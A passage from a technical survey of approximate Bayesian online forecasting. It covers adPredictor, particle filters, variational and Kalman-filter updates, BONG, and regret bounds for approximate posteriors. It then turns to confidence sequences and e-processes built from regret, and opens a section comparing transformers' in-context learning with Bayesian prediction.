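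adPredictor tied for first place in one company-wide contest and won the next on accuracy. By summer 2009 it had replaced Bing's previous predictor for all search advertising. Quiñonero Candela and colleagues report that its forecasts were well calibrated, so that ads with a predicted 2% chance of a click got clicks about 2% of the time. They compare it with *naive Bayes*, which treats every feature as independent evidence. If two features always appear together and each suggests odds of 4 to 1, naive Bayes multiplies them to get 16 to 1. adPredictor updates the weights jointly, so the two share a single correction. Adjusting the naive Bayes probabilities afterwards fixed their calibration but could not improve the ranking of the ads, because the adjustment keeps them in the same order.

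adPredictor drops correlations after each update, so it can become too sure of individual weights, as in the example with two weights. This matters most when familiar features appear in new combinations. There is also a difficulty that no better approximation would remove. The forecasts decide which ads people see, and so which outcomes the system can learn from. An ad with 3 clicks from 12 displays has a lower click rate than one with 30 from 100, but its true rate is much less certain. Under a uniform prior, the standard deviations are 0.12 and 0.05. Showing the first ad more often might reveal that it is the better one, and the variances in adPredictor make it possible to choose ads partly for this reason.

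### Particle filters

A *particle filter* represents the belief as a list of possible parameter values, called particles, and can therefore have any shape. The forecaster draws, say, 1,000 particles from the prior and does the following each round:

1. Average the particles' forecasts, using their current weights.
2. When the observation arrives, multiply each particle's weight by its likelihood, and rescale the weights.
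3. If a few particles have most of the weight, *resample*: draw 1,000 new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights, and make the weights equal again.

This works well for a moving robot. After resampling, many particles are copies of each other, but the random motion in the model soon spreads them out. If the parameter is fixed, nothing separates the copies. Resampling can only remove values, so the particles eventually all become copies of a single value. With 1,000 particles and resampling every round, this takes about 2,000 rounds on average if the data are uninformative, and fewer if they are informative. After that, the forecaster has no uncertainty left and cannot learn anything more.

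Without resampling, the method is exponential weights with 1,000 randomly chosen particles as the experts. Its regret relative to the best particle stays below 7 nats, but that particle may itself predict poorly. For a fair coin and a uniform prior, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.005 after 10,000 tosses, and about 20 of the 1,000 particles lie within two standard deviations of its center. After a million tosses, only about two do. More parameters make particles near the posterior's center far rarer. If the posterior covers a tenth of the prior's range in each of ten dimensions, a particle has a one in ten billion chance of landing there.

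Adding random noise to the particles keeps them apart, but this amounts to assuming that a fixed parameter drifts, so the forecaster gradually forgets old data. The forecaster can instead move each particle by random steps that leave the posterior unchanged. Those steps require the likelihood of the whole stream, so the forecaster has to store all the data unless a few numbers can summarize it.

### Streaming variational Bayes

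*Variational* methods turn the update into an optimization problem. *Streaming variational Bayes*, which Tamara Broderick and colleagues introduced in 2013, uses the last approximation $q_{t-1}$ as the prior for the next observation. In its one-observation form, the new approximation is the member of a chosen family that minimizes

$$E_{\theta\sim q}\big[-\log p(x_t\mid\theta)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_{t-1}).$$

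The first term is lower for distributions that fit the new observation, and the second keeps $q$ close to the previous belief, $q_{t-1}$. If $q$ could be any distribution, the minimizer would be the exact Bayesian update of $q_{t-1}$.

This is the same as minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{exact})$, the reverse of the divergence in moment matching. This divergence heavily penalizes a $q$ that puts weight where the exact posterior has almost none, so the result is often too narrow. Suppose the exact posterior of two parameters is normal, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If $q$ must treat them as independent, moment matching gives each a variance of 1, while the variational method gives each a variance of 0.19. When the belief is too narrow, the gain is too small and the forecaster learns too slowly from later data.

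Solving an optimization problem after every observation also takes time. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation*, use a faster version that replaces the first term with a straight-line approximation at the current mean and standard deviation. The normal mean $m$ then has the simple update

$$m' = m - \eta\,\sigma^2\,\frac{\partial}{\partial m}E_{\theta\sim q}\big[\ell_t(\theta)\big],$$

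where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the standard deviation has a similar one. This can go badly wrong when the belief is wide. In the earlier example with prior $N(0,4)$, noise variance 1 and a first observation of 2, the exact posterior is $N(1.6, 0.8)$. With log loss and $\eta = 1$, the straight-line version gives $N(8, 0.22)$, far past the observation and much too certain. A smaller $\eta$ prevents this, but someone has to choose it.

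### Kalman filters for neural networks

The *extended Kalman filter* approximates the model's predictions with a linear function of the parameters, then applies Bayes's rule unchanged. Sharad Singhal and Lance Wu used it to train neural networks in 1989. Let $h(\theta)$ be the network's prediction for the current input, given parameters $\theta$. The filter computes the prediction $\hat y = h(m)$ at the current mean $m$ and the derivatives $H$ of $h$ at $m$, and treats the network as the linear function $\hat y + H(\theta - m)$. The ordinary Kalman formulas then give the gain and the new belief.

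For a yes-or-no outcome, the filter uses the variance $\hat y(1-\hat y)$ in place of the sensor noise. For the probit coin, its forecasts after one, two and three heads are 0.650, 0.725 and 0.771, compared with exact values of 0.667, 0.750 and 0.800. The forecasts move too little in this example, and their errors are several times those of assumed density filtering. But the filter needs only the network's output and slopes, which standard software computes for any network.

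Memory is the main limit. With $P$ parameters, the covariance matrix has $P^2$ entries. Keeping only the variances reduces the number to $P$ but loses all correlations. One compromise is to approximate the inverse covariance matrix by a diagonal matrix plus $WW^\top$, where $W has only $R$ columns. For the network with 57,722 parameters and $R = 10$, the mean and this approximation together take about 690,000 numbers, compared with 3.3 billion for the full covariance matrix.

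### One natural-gradient step

Jones, Chang and Murphy (2024), in *Bayesian Online Natural Gradient (BONG)*, found a rule that includes the extended Kalman filter as a special case. The method drops the KL term from the variational objective and takes exactly one step uphill on the expected log-likelihood. If $\psi$ stands for the numbers that describe the approximation, the update is

$$\psi_t = \psi_{t-1} + F^{-1}\,\nabla_\psi\, E_{\theta\sim q_\psi}\big[\log p(x_t\mid\theta)\big],$$

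with the gradient taken at $\psi_{t-1}$. Here $F$ is the Fisher information of the approximating family. Multiplying by its inverse gives the *natural gradient*, which measures the size of a step by how much the distribution changes instead of how much the numbers describing it change.

Dropping the KL term makes no difference on the first step, because that step starts at the prior, where the KL divergence is at its minimum and its slope is therefore zero. From the second step on, the term would pull the belief back toward the prior.

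For conjugate models, the single step equals the exact update. Let the likelihood be $\exp\{\theta\cdot y - A(\theta) - b(y)\}$ and the belief proportional to $\exp\{\chi\cdot\theta - \nu A(\theta)\}$. The expected log-likelihood is

$$y\cdot E[\theta] - E[A(\theta)] - b(y).$$

The expected log-likelihood is linear in $E[\theta]$ and $-E[A(\theta)]$, with slopes $y$ and 1. In an exponential family, the natural gradient with respect to $\chi$ and $\nu$ is the ordinary gradient with respect to those expected values. The step therefore adds $y$ to $\chi$ and 1 to $\nu$, exactly as Bayes's rule does. A second step without the KL term would add them again and count the same observation twice.

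With a normal belief $N(\mu, \Sigma)$, the update becomes

$$\Sigma'^{-1} = \Sigma^{-1} - E\big[\nabla^2\log p(x_t\mid\theta)\big], \qquad \mu' = \mu + \Sigma'\,E\big[\nabla\log p(x_t\mid\theta)\big].$$

For the prior $N(0,4)$ and the observation 2, this gives the exact posterior, $N(1.6, 0.8)$. An ordinary gradient step of size 1 on the mean and variance gives $N(2, 3.5)$.

In a neural network, the two expectations have no formula. One can estimate them from random samples of the parameters or linearize the network around the current mean. Jones and colleagues prove that the linearized version is the extended Kalman filter in the form used for classification. The filter is much older than their work, but their derivation explains why it resembles Bayesian updating and how to adapt it to beliefs described by fewer numbers.

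### Experiments with BONG

Jones and colleagues compared four update rules:

| Method | Quantity it improves | Steps per observation |
|---|---|---|
| BONG | Expected log-likelihood | One natural-gradient step |
| BOG | Expected log-likelihood | One ordinary gradient step |
| Bayesian learning rule | Expected log-likelihood minus KL | One or more natural-gradient steps |
| Bayes by Backprop | Expected log-likelihood minus KL | One or more ordinary gradient steps |

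Combining these with four ways of computing the curvature and five ways of describing the belief gave 80 algorithms. In the main task, the network of 57,722 parameters learned to recognize handwritten digits from up to 2,000 images, seen one at a time. The score was the log loss on 10,000 other images, over five runs.

BONG with a linearized network did best. The linearized Bayesian learning rule came close but was much slower, and Bayes by Backprop generally did poorly. Linearizing also beat estimating the expectations from 100 random samples. Estimating the exact curvature worked very badly, even from 1,000 samples. A matrix $W$ with 5 to 10 columns often worked as well as the full covariance matrix.

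On a second task, a network with 881 parameters predicted the force at one joint of a robot arm. With one step per observation, BONG and the Bayesian learning rule were indistinguishable, and the two methods with ordinary gradients were much worse. With ten steps, Bayes by Backprop came close to BONG but took nearly ten times as long. With a single step, the Bayesian learning rule matched BONG only at the largest of five step sizes, which ranged from 0.005 to 0.5.

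These results support taking a single natural-gradient step of fixed size, which is fast and needs no tuning. They do not show that leaving out the KL term itself improves predictions, because the Bayesian learning rule with one step of size 1 is mathematically the same as BONG. The networks were small, and the data came from a source that did not change. Scoring on separate test images leaves out the losses incurred during learning.

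### What approximation adds to regret

A good approximation at the end of a stream does not guarantee good forecasts along the way. Ohn points out that two sequences of beliefs can approach the right parameter value equally fast and still give different forecasts in every round. Before 2026, the general bounds for approximate methods allowed regret of order $\sqrt n$ over $n$ rounds, apart from one result for variational Bayes with normal distributions. Ignoring constants, this is 100 after 10,000 rounds, whereas the logarithmic regret of exact updating is about 9.

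In August 2026 Ohn proved a sharper bound that uses two distances. Let $\theta^*$ be the target parameter value. The first distance, $\varepsilon_t$, is the typical distance between $\theta^*$ and values drawn from the exact posterior. The second, $\alpha_t$, is the typical *Wasserstein distance* between the approximate and exact posteriors, which measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Both are root-mean-square distances. The expected regret then satisfies

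$$\text{regret}_{\text{approx}} \le \text{regret}_{\text{exact}} + L\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}\big(\varepsilon_t\alpha_t + \alpha_t^2\big),$$

where $L$ is a constant that depends on the model.

The product appears because the expected loss is flat at its minimum. Near $\theta^*$ it grows roughly with the square of the distance. If the exact posterior is at distance $\varepsilon$ and the approximation moves it by up to $\alpha$ more, the loss rises by at most about

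$$(\varepsilon+\alpha)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 2\varepsilon\alpha + \alpha^2 .$$

The same approximation error therefore does less harm as the exact posterior narrows. A simpler argument that ignored the flat minimum would just add up the $\alpha_t$. With $\varepsilon_t = 1/\sqrt t$, 10,000 rounds and constants of 1, the two sums are:

| Approximation error $\alpha_t$ | Sum of $\alpha_t$ | Ohn's sum |
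|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt t$ | 199 | 20 |
| $1/t^{1/4}$ | 1,332 | 235 |
| 0.1 in every round | 1,000 | 120 |

In the first row, each term of Ohn's sum is $2/t$, so the sum grows like $2\ln n$. In the last row, the approximation never improves, so the sum eventually grows in proportion to $n$.

Unlike Kakade and Ng's guarantees, this one does not cover adversarial outcomes. It assumes that a single $\theta^*$ is right in every round, meaning that the expected gradient of the loss at $\theta^*$, given the past, is always zero. A parameter that drifts or jumps violates this assumption. The general sufficient conditions also require a bounded parameter space and a smooth loss.

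### Three worked cases

Ohn applies the bound to linear and logistic regression, among other models, and gets regret of order $\ln n$. The forecaster uses a Gibbs posterior and samples from it with a *Langevin algorithm*, which repeatedly takes a small step toward higher posterior density and adds random noise. Both $\varepsilon_t$ and $\alpha_t$ shrink like $1/\sqrt t$, as in the first row of the table.

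The conditions for this case are strict because Ohn adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss in every round to make sure that the posterior narrows. The inputs $x_t$ are known before the outcome, so the expected slope at $\theta^*$ is some multiple of $x_t$ plus $\lambda\theta^*$. This case requires that slope to be zero in every round, which is possible only if $\theta^*$ is zero or every input vector lies along the same line as $\theta^*$. Repeated tosses of one coin satisfy this, but an ordinary regression with several varying inputs generally does not.

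The algorithm also restarts sampling from a fixed point after each observation, using all the data so far, so it is not a streaming update in the usual sense. Errors cannot build up because it never uses an approximation as the next prior, but even one sampling step per round requires about 50 million evaluations of the loss gradient over 10,000 rounds. The bound itself would apply to TrueSkill or BONG if someone showed that their $\alpha_t$ shrinks fast enough. Ohn cites separate 2026 results by Lee and colleagues, who proved that the accumulated error of certain sequential variational methods becomes negligible by the end of a long stream.

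The other two cases have infinitely many parameters, and even the exact forecaster's regret grows like a power of $n$. In one, each round concerns one item from an infinite list, such as a coin with its own unknown bias. Later items appear less often, and their parameters tend to be closer to zero. The approximate forecaster updates only the first $m$ items and keeps the prior for the rest. If item $j$ appears with frequency proportional to $1/j^2$ and the parameters shrink at a moderate rate (smoothness 1 in Ohn's terms), the best possible regret is of order $n^{1/5}$, or about 16 over a million rounds. Updating about 16 items is enough to achieve this, whereas the exact forecaster would store about 1,000. These figures leave out constants.

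The third case is Gaussian process regression. Ohn represents the unknown function with a limited number of fixed components and updates only those, much as in recursive least squares. For a function of one input with smoothness 2, the total work over 10,000 rounds falls from about $10^{12}$ to about $4\times10^5$, while regret grows at the same rate. The relevant measure of error is the distance between the approximate and exact posteriors, which shrinks as the exact posterior narrows. Their KL divergence does not have to vanish. The forecaster must know the smoothness and the stream's length in advance to choose the number of components.

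### Combining several approximate learners

Users of these methods must choose a learning rate, a prior and a family of approximations before seeing the data. In July 2026, Jun and Ohn proposed running several versions at once, treating each as an expert with its own approximate posterior. The combined belief is the average of these posteriors, weighted by exponential weights.

The guarantee depends on how one scores the experts. If an expert's score is the log loss of its average forecast, the usual bound of $\ln K$ nats for $K$ experts (2.1 nats for eight) applies, however the experts made their forecasts.

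The alternative is to average the losses of the individual parameter values, as SafeBayes does. For bounded losses, the extra loss over $n$ rounds with $K$ experts is then of order $\sqrt{n\ln K}$. Ignoring constants, this is about 144 for eight experts and 10,000 rounds. Averaging the losses is right when the average loss is the target, as in one of Jun and Ohn's applications, where the forecaster sets the width of prediction intervals.

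The two scores can rank experts differently. Suppose two experts both have a mean of 0, but one is certain of it and the other has a variance of 1. If the loss is squared error and the outcome is 2, the average loss is 4 for the certain expert and 5 for the uncertain one. Jun and Ohn's other score, which is minus the logarithm of the average of $e^{-\text{loss}}$ over the belief, is 4 for the certain expert and 1.88 for the uncertain one. In one of their experiments, the outcomes lay near 2 or −2 at random, and the model assumed a single central value. The combination based on average losses quickly became far too certain, while the one based on the other score remained uncertain.

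Jun and Ohn also tested the method on six real datasets, with eight learning rates for each type of learner. The best learning rate varied between datasets, but the combination performed nearly as well as the best one each time. In simulated Gaussian process regressions with ten inputs, it performed nearly as well as the best of six fixed settings for how quickly the function varies. When the function changed after 1,000 and 2,000 rounds, the weights shifted to more suitable settings. Each expert used only the latest 250 observations in that test, so part of the adaptation came from discarding old data.

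Running $K$ learners takes about $K$ times as much computation as running one. If every learner drops the same correlations, they can all underestimate the uncertainty in the same weights, and choosing among their learning rates may not correct this error.

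## Tests and confidence sets built from online predictors, 2020–2026

Forecasts from an approximate posterior can give confidence sets with a proven error rate, even when the posterior is so narrow that its own 95% interval often misses the true value. The method goes back to Robbins's confidence sequences, and statisticians and computer scientists have recently used it to turn regret bounds into confidence sets.

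### How regret sets the width

Suppose that a parameter value $\theta^*$ describes the source, and that a forecaster of any kind announces $p_t$ before each $x_t$. Their probabilities for the stream have the ratio

$$M_n = \prod_{t=1}^n \frac{p_t(x_t)}{p(x_t\mid\theta^*)} .$$

This is the test martingale from the section on testing, with $\theta^*$ as the hypothesis. By Ville's inequality, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the forecaster's total loss never falls more than $\ln(1/\alpha)$ below that of $\theta^*$.

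A statistician who does not know $\theta^*$ keeps every value of $\theta$ for which this is true. Let $L_n(\theta)$ be the total log loss of $\theta$. The forecaster's loss is the best loss in hindsight plus the regret $R_n$, so the set is

$$C_n = \Big\{\theta : L_n(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} L_n(\theta') < R_n + \ln\frac1\alpha\Big\}.$$

These sets form a confidence sequence, and lower regret makes them smaller. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (Kirschner, Krause and colleagues, 2025) and *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (Clerico, Flynn and colleagues, 2025) give nearly the same version of this result, developed in parallel.

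After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the best bias in hindsight has a loss of 67.3 nats. Laplace's rule has a loss of 69.4 nats, so its regret is 2.1 nats. The 95% confidence set contains every bias whose loss is within $2.1 + \ln 20 \approx 5.1$ nats of the best, which gives the interval from 0.44 to 0.75 in the section on testing. The ordinary interval, 0.50 to 0.70, contains the biases within about 1.9 nats.

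In return for the extra width, the 5% limit on errors holds wherever the experimenter stops.

The guarantee holds for bad forecasters too, but their sets are larger:

| Forecaster | Regret, 60 heads in 100 | 95% set | Regret, 600 heads in 1,000 | 95% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 to 0.71 | 0 | 0.56 to 0.64 |
| Laplace's rule | 2.1 | 0.44 to 0.75 | 3.2 | 0.54 to 0.65 |
| Always ½ | 2.0 | 0.44 to 0.74 | 20.1 | 0.49 to 0.70 |

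Someone who chose 0.6 before the first toss was lucky. A forecaster who always predicts ½ can never exclude a bias of ½, because the forecaster's predictions and that hypothesis have the same loss on every sequence of tosses.

### Posteriors as raw material

If the forecasts are exactly Bayesian, the set has an even simpler form, which Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas published in 2020. It contains every value whose posterior density is more than $\alpha$ times its prior density. For the 60 heads and a uniform prior, the 95% set has a posterior probability of about 99.9%, whereas the usual 95% Bayesian interval has a posterior probability of 95%.

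The prior also affects the two kinds of interval differently. In the earlier example with a prior of $N(0,4)$, noise variance 1 and observations 2 and 1, the 95% posterior interval runs from 0.03 to 2.64. The confidence set runs from −0.58 to 3.58, centered on the data average of 1.5. If the prior is $N(10,4)$, the posterior interval moves to 1.14 to 3.75, which excludes the true mean if that mean is 1. The confidence set stays centered on 1.5 and widens to −1.98 to 4.98. A bad prior makes the confidence set larger but does not raise its error rate, as long as the statistician chose the prior before seeing the data.

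Kirschner and colleagues' general method, *sequential likelihood mixing*, lets the forecaster average the likelihood over any distribution that depends only on past data. This distribution can be an approximate posterior, a list of samples or a single estimate. If all the particles in a particle filter become copies of one value, the confidence sets are still valid, but they stop narrowing around the true value.

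A version for variational methods needs only a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. The bound falls short of $\ln Z_n$ by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{exact})$, where $q$ is the approximate posterior, and using it raises the threshold by this amount. In the earlier example of two parameters with a correlation of 0.9, the approximation gave each a variance of 0.19 instead of 1. Intervals taken directly from the approximation would be less than half as wide as they should be, but in the confidence set the same error adds only 0.83 nats to the threshold.

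### Regression with inputs chosen along the way

When a website uses earlier clicks to choose its next ad, its inputs depend partly on past outcomes, so the usual theory for regression intervals does not apply. The martingale argument still holds because each input is known before its outcome.

For linear regression, the standard confidence set since 2011 has been the one by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori, Dávid Pál and Csaba Szepesvári, which requires a known limit on the length of the coefficient vector. Kirschner and colleagues construct a set that doesn't require this limit, and when the limit is known, they improve the earlier bound by up to a factor of two.

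Clerico and colleagues study *generalized linear models*, such as linear and logistic regression. Like Kakade and Ng, they assume a limit on the second derivative of the loss with respect to $z = x_t^\top\theta$, written here as $M$. Let $\hat\theta$ be the estimate with a ridge penalty of $\|\theta\|^2/2\gamma^2$. For $d$ inputs with total length at most 1, their set contains every $\theta$ with

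$$L_n(\theta) - L_n(\hat\theta) \le \frac{\|\hat\theta\|^2}{2\gamma^2} + \frac d2\ln\Big(1 + \frac{nM\gamma^2}{d}\Big) + \ln\frac1\alpha .$$

The first two terms are Kakade and Ng's regret bound. Most earlier confidence sets for these models had extra factors that grow as the smallest second derivative shrinks, and in logistic regression that derivative is tiny when $z$ is large.

The forecaster in such a proof is never run, so it can use information that no real forecaster would have. For the case where the inputs do not depend on the outcomes and the sample size is fixed, Clerico and colleagues use a forecaster that is given all the inputs in advance and has a prior centered on the true coefficients. Its forecasts still come before the outcomes, so $M_n$ is still a test martingale. In linear regression with 10 coefficients, its regret is at most 5.5 nats plus half of $E$, the excess loss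 of the true coefficients over the best ones. At 95% confidence, $E \le 5.5 + E/2 + 3.0$, so $E$ is at most 17 nats, whatever the sample size.

For the same 10 coefficients, with 10,000 observations and an estimate of length 3, the thresholds compare as follows:

| Region for the coefficients | Inputs may depend on outcomes | Valid at any stopping time | Threshold (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fixed-sample region | no | no | 9.2 |
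| Imaginary forecaster who knows the inputs | no | no | 17.0 |
| Kakade and Ng's bound, with $\gamma = 1$ | yes | yes | 42.0 |

The last region is about twice as wide in each direction as the first. The confidence level accounts for only 3.0 of its 42 nats, and raising that level from 95% to 99.9% would add 3.9 more. For linear models whose inputs depend on outcomes, Clerico and colleagues' bounds match a lower bound that Tor Lattimore proved in 2023.

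The size of a confidence set based on a regret bound depends on how tight a bound has been proved. Kirschner and colleagues give an example for logistic regression that uses Foster and colleagues' bound, which has a constant of 10 per coefficient. With 10 coefficients, a maximum length of 3 and 10,000 rounds, the threshold is about 735 nats. Clerico and colleagues' formula gives about 35 nats for an estimate of length 3.

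If only $s$ of the $d$ coefficients are nonzero and $s$ is small, a suitable prior reduces the regret from order $d\ln n$ to order $s\ln n$. Clerico and colleagues use this to build smaller sets, but the statistician must know $s$ and a bound on the coefficients' size. These sets also require the forecaster's actual predictions, which take a lot of computation because the prior covers every possible subset of coefficients. In logistic regression, the sets' width is proportional to one over the smallest second derivative, a factor of about 22,000 if $z$ can be as large as 10. Clerico and colleagues consider the remaining looseness in such models the most exciting open question.

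### Betting and e-processes

In Ville's game, $M_n$ was a gambler's wealth. If $W_n$ is that wealth and $W_n^*$ is what the best fixed bet in hindsight would have earned, then

$$\ln W_n = \ln W_n^* - R_n .$$

After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the best fixed bet against a fair coin would have earned 2.0 nats. A gambler who follows Laplace's rule earns 2.1 nats less than that (the regret), so a starting stake of 1 unit has shrunk to 0.91. After 66 heads in 100 tosses, the best fixed bet would have earned 5.2 nats and the regret is again 2.1 nats. The difference is just enough to reject a fair coin at the 5% level.

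Betting can test a hypothesis without a full probability model. *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (Waudby-Smith, Sandoval and Jordan, 2025) covers, among other hypotheses, the hypothesis that observations between 0 and 1 have mean $m_0$. Each round the gambler chooses a stake $\lambda_t$, and the gambler's wealth is multiplied by $1 + \lambda_t(x_t - m_0)$. The stake is limited so that wealth cannot go negative. If the mean is $m_0$, the expected multiplier is 1, whatever the distribution's shape. For coin tosses, choosing a stake is equivalent to choosing a forecast, but the same bets also work for fractional observations, such as the share of a page that each visitor reads.

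Waudby-Smith and colleagues prove that for independent observations, any betting rule whose regret grows more slowly than $n$ on every stream has the highest possible long-run growth rate. Under mild conditions and for small $\alpha$, the average number of observations such a rule needs to reject a false hypothesis is about $\ln(1/\alpha)$ divided by that rate. They note that the online Newton step, a popular way to choose stakes, has no such regret bound and can be slower.

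Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2026) prove a general lower bound on the sample size in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*. For a coin with bias 0.7, evidence against a fair coin can grow by at most 0.082 nats per toss on average, so any test with a 5% error rate needs at least 36 tosses on average. A test based on Laplace's rule needs roughly 60 because its growth must also offset its regret. With an error rate of one in a million, the lower bound is 168 tosses and Laplace's rule needs about 200.

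Testing a hypothesis that contains several distributions requires an *e-process*, a nonnegative process whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time under each of those distributions. For each distribution, the e-process must stay at or below some process that starts at no more than 1 and has no upward drift, but this bounding process may differ between distributions. Rejecting the hypothesis when the e-process reaches $1/\alpha$ therefore limits the probability of a false alarm to $\alpha$ under all of them. Agrawal and colleagues note that for some hypotheses, any process that has no upward drift under all the distributions at once can only decline, so it is useless as a test, while an e-process still works.

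An e-process can also replace the Bayes factor for the hypothesis that a coin's bias is at most ½, which reached 31 after only four heads. Its denominator is the highest probability that any bias up to ½ gives the stream, rather than an average over those biases. The result never exceeds the ratio for any one of those biases, so it is an e-process. After four heads it is 6.2. If every toss lands heads, it first passes 20 on the seventh toss, and a fair coin has a 1 in 128 chance of giving seven heads in a row.

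### From ln n to ln ln n

Regret matters most when the truth is close to the hypothesis. If the data are normal with variance 1 and the mean is a small distance $\Delta$ from the hypothesis, Roger Farrell's 1964 lower bound implies that the sample size must be at least of order $\Delta^{-2}\ln\ln(1/\Delta)$. Agrawal and colleagues extend this to much broader classes of distributions. A gambler with regret of order $\ln n$ needs a sample of order $\Delta^{-2}\ln(1/\Delta)$, so matching Farrell's order requires regret of order $\ln\ln n$.

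Such low regret is possible on *typical* streams, where the gambler never becomes rich. If the hypothesis is true, Ville's inequality implies that most streams are typical. Agrawal and Ramdas study this for unbounded data in *Eventually LIL Regret* (2026; first version December 2025). A fixed bet $\eta$ earns $\exp(\eta S_n - \eta^2V_n/2)$, where $S_n$ is the sum of the observations and $V_n$ is a running measure of their variance. For normal data with variance 1, $V_n = n$. With $V_n = \sum x_t^2$, the method works for any distribution symmetric around zero, even one with no mean.

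The best bet in hindsight is $S_n/V_n$, which shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt n$ if the true mean is zero. A normal prior on $\eta$ gives its neighborhood a weight proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, hence a regret of about $\tfrac12\ln n$. In the 1960s Robbins and Siegmund had used a prior with a sharp peak at zero,

$$\pi(\eta) \propto \frac{1}{|\eta|\,\ln\frac{c}{|\eta|}\,\big(\ln\ln\frac{c}{|\eta|}\big)^2}, \qquad |\eta|\le 1 .$$

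With $c = 17.9$, this prior has 46% of its weight within 0.001 of zero, compared with 0.08% for a standard normal prior. After a million observations with $V_n = n$, the regrets in nats are:

| Average of the observations | Standard normal prior | Robbins's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.0023 (the size at which the law of the iterated logarithm sets its limit) | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 11.4 | about 2,000,000 |

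Agrawal and Ramdas prove that if the wealth stays bounded while $V_n$ grows without limit, the regret under Robbins's prior is eventually at most $(1+\varepsilon)\ln\ln V_n$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$. This holds for every individual stream that meets the condition. They use probability only to show that almost every stream meets it when the hypothesis is true.

This prior puts no weight on bets larger than 1, so if the mean is 3, the wealth grows by 2.5 nats per observation instead of 4.5 (last row of the table). This matters little in an ordinary 5% test, because either rate leads to rejection almost at once.

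The gain in precision is also modest. For normal data with variance 1, the 95% intervals for the mean have these half-widths, in units of $1/\sqrt n$:

| Observations | Fixed sample | Standard normal prior | Robbins's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| $10^6$ | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| $10^{12}$ | 2.0 | 5.8 | 4.2 |

Agrawal and Ramdas described the conflict between low regret and fast growth as "apparently inherent". Their next paper, *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data* (Agrawal and Ramdas, 2026; first released in April 2026), resolved it for observations between 0 and 1. They extend Robbins's prior to every bet that cannot make the wealth negative. Its density still peaks at zero but never falls below a fixed fraction of the uniform prior's. For the hypothesis that the mean is ½, that fraction is about a third, so the regret is at most 1.1 nats above the uniform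 prior's. The extended prior therefore has regret of order $\ln n$ on every stream, including adversarial ones, and $\ln\ln n$ on typical streams, and it has the highest growth rate when the hypothesis is false.

A uniform prior cannot do this. Over a million coin tosses, its regret against a fair coin is at least 6.0 nats, whatever the outcomes. This bound follows from a lemma that two AI models, GPT-6.1-Sol and Opus-5.5, suggested to Agrawal and Ramdas.

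The new prior gives narrower confidence sets because a gambler who uses it has unbounded wealth whenever the data keep straying further from the hypothesis than the law of the iterated logarithm allows. Low regret under a true hypothesis is not enough to narrow the sets. A gambler could start with one unit of money, set half aside, and bet the rest with a uniform prior. If the hypothesis is true, the law limits even the best fixed bet's winnings to about $\ln\ln n$ nats. The gambler always has at least half a unit, so the regret is at most 0.7 nats more than that, but the confidence sets are no narrower than those from betting everything with the uniform prior.

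For unbounded data, Agrawal and Ramdas suggest mixing the normal prior with Robbins's prior. An equal mixture has regret at most 0.7 nats above the smaller of the two priors' regrets. It combines low regret on typical streams with the highest growth rate, but a single extreme observation can still make the regret arbitrarily large.

### When the hypothesis itself is wrong

The error guarantee holds however badly the forecaster predicts, but it requires $\theta^*$ to describe the source, because only then is $M_n$ a test martingale. Suppose the model allows biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and the forecaster starts with equal weights. When heads lead by three, the forecaster's probability for the stream is 32.5 times that of the 0.2 coin, so the 95% set excludes 0.2. When tails lead by three, it excludes 0.8. If the coin is fair, both leads eventually occur with probability 1, so each value is excluded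 at some point. If the true bias is 0.6, the better value is 0.8, but the set excludes it at some point with probability 30%, which is above the 5% limit.

Confidence sets can keep a guarantee even when the model is wrong. Kirschner and colleagues show that the sets for linear regression remain valid if the noise is not normal but is *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that $E[e^{\eta\varepsilon}] \le e^{\sigma^2\eta^2/2}$ for every $\eta$. Mean-zero noise that always lies between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$ is sub-Gaussian. They also show that if the model contains every mixture of its own distributions, the set covers the member closest to the source in KL divergence. A model with all biases from 0.2 to 0.8 has this property, so if the true bias is 0.9, the set contains 0.8 with the stated probability.

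Raising the likelihoods to a power, as in a Gibbs posterior, can also help. For the coin with bias 0.6 and the two-value model, Grünwald and van Ommen's condition gives a power of 0.292. Tails must then lead by ten before the set excludes 0.8, which happens with probability 1.7%. However, the statistician has to know a suitable power in advance.

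## Transformers compared with Bayesian predictors, 2021–2026

Unlike all the forecasters so far, a language model has no update rule that someone wrote down. Its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed once training ends, yet its forecasts improve as it processes more text. Researchers call this improvement *in-context learning*. For example, if the text is a long record of tosses from a biased coin, the model's probability for heads moves toward the share of heads in the record.

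A network can learn to make Bayesian forecasts without anyone programming Bayes's rule into it. Suppose it trains on millions of short streams, each from a new coin whose bias toward heads is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. Of the streams that start with a head, 68% continue with another head, so 0.68 is the forecast with the lowest average log loss, and it is also the Bayesian forecast. If the network forecasts 0.5 after a first head, its average log loss is 0.096 bits higher, and training pushes the forecast toward 0.68.

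The same argument works after any beginning. Let $Q_B$ be the posterior predictive distribution and $Q$ any other forecast. Among training streams with the same beginning, the next observation has distribution $Q_B$, so

$$\text{expected loss of } Q = \text{expected loss of } Q_B + E\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q_B\,\|\,Q)\big].$$

The last term is zero only if $Q = Q_B$, so a network that minimizes its training loss must give the Bayesian forecasts if it is large enough and trains for long enough.

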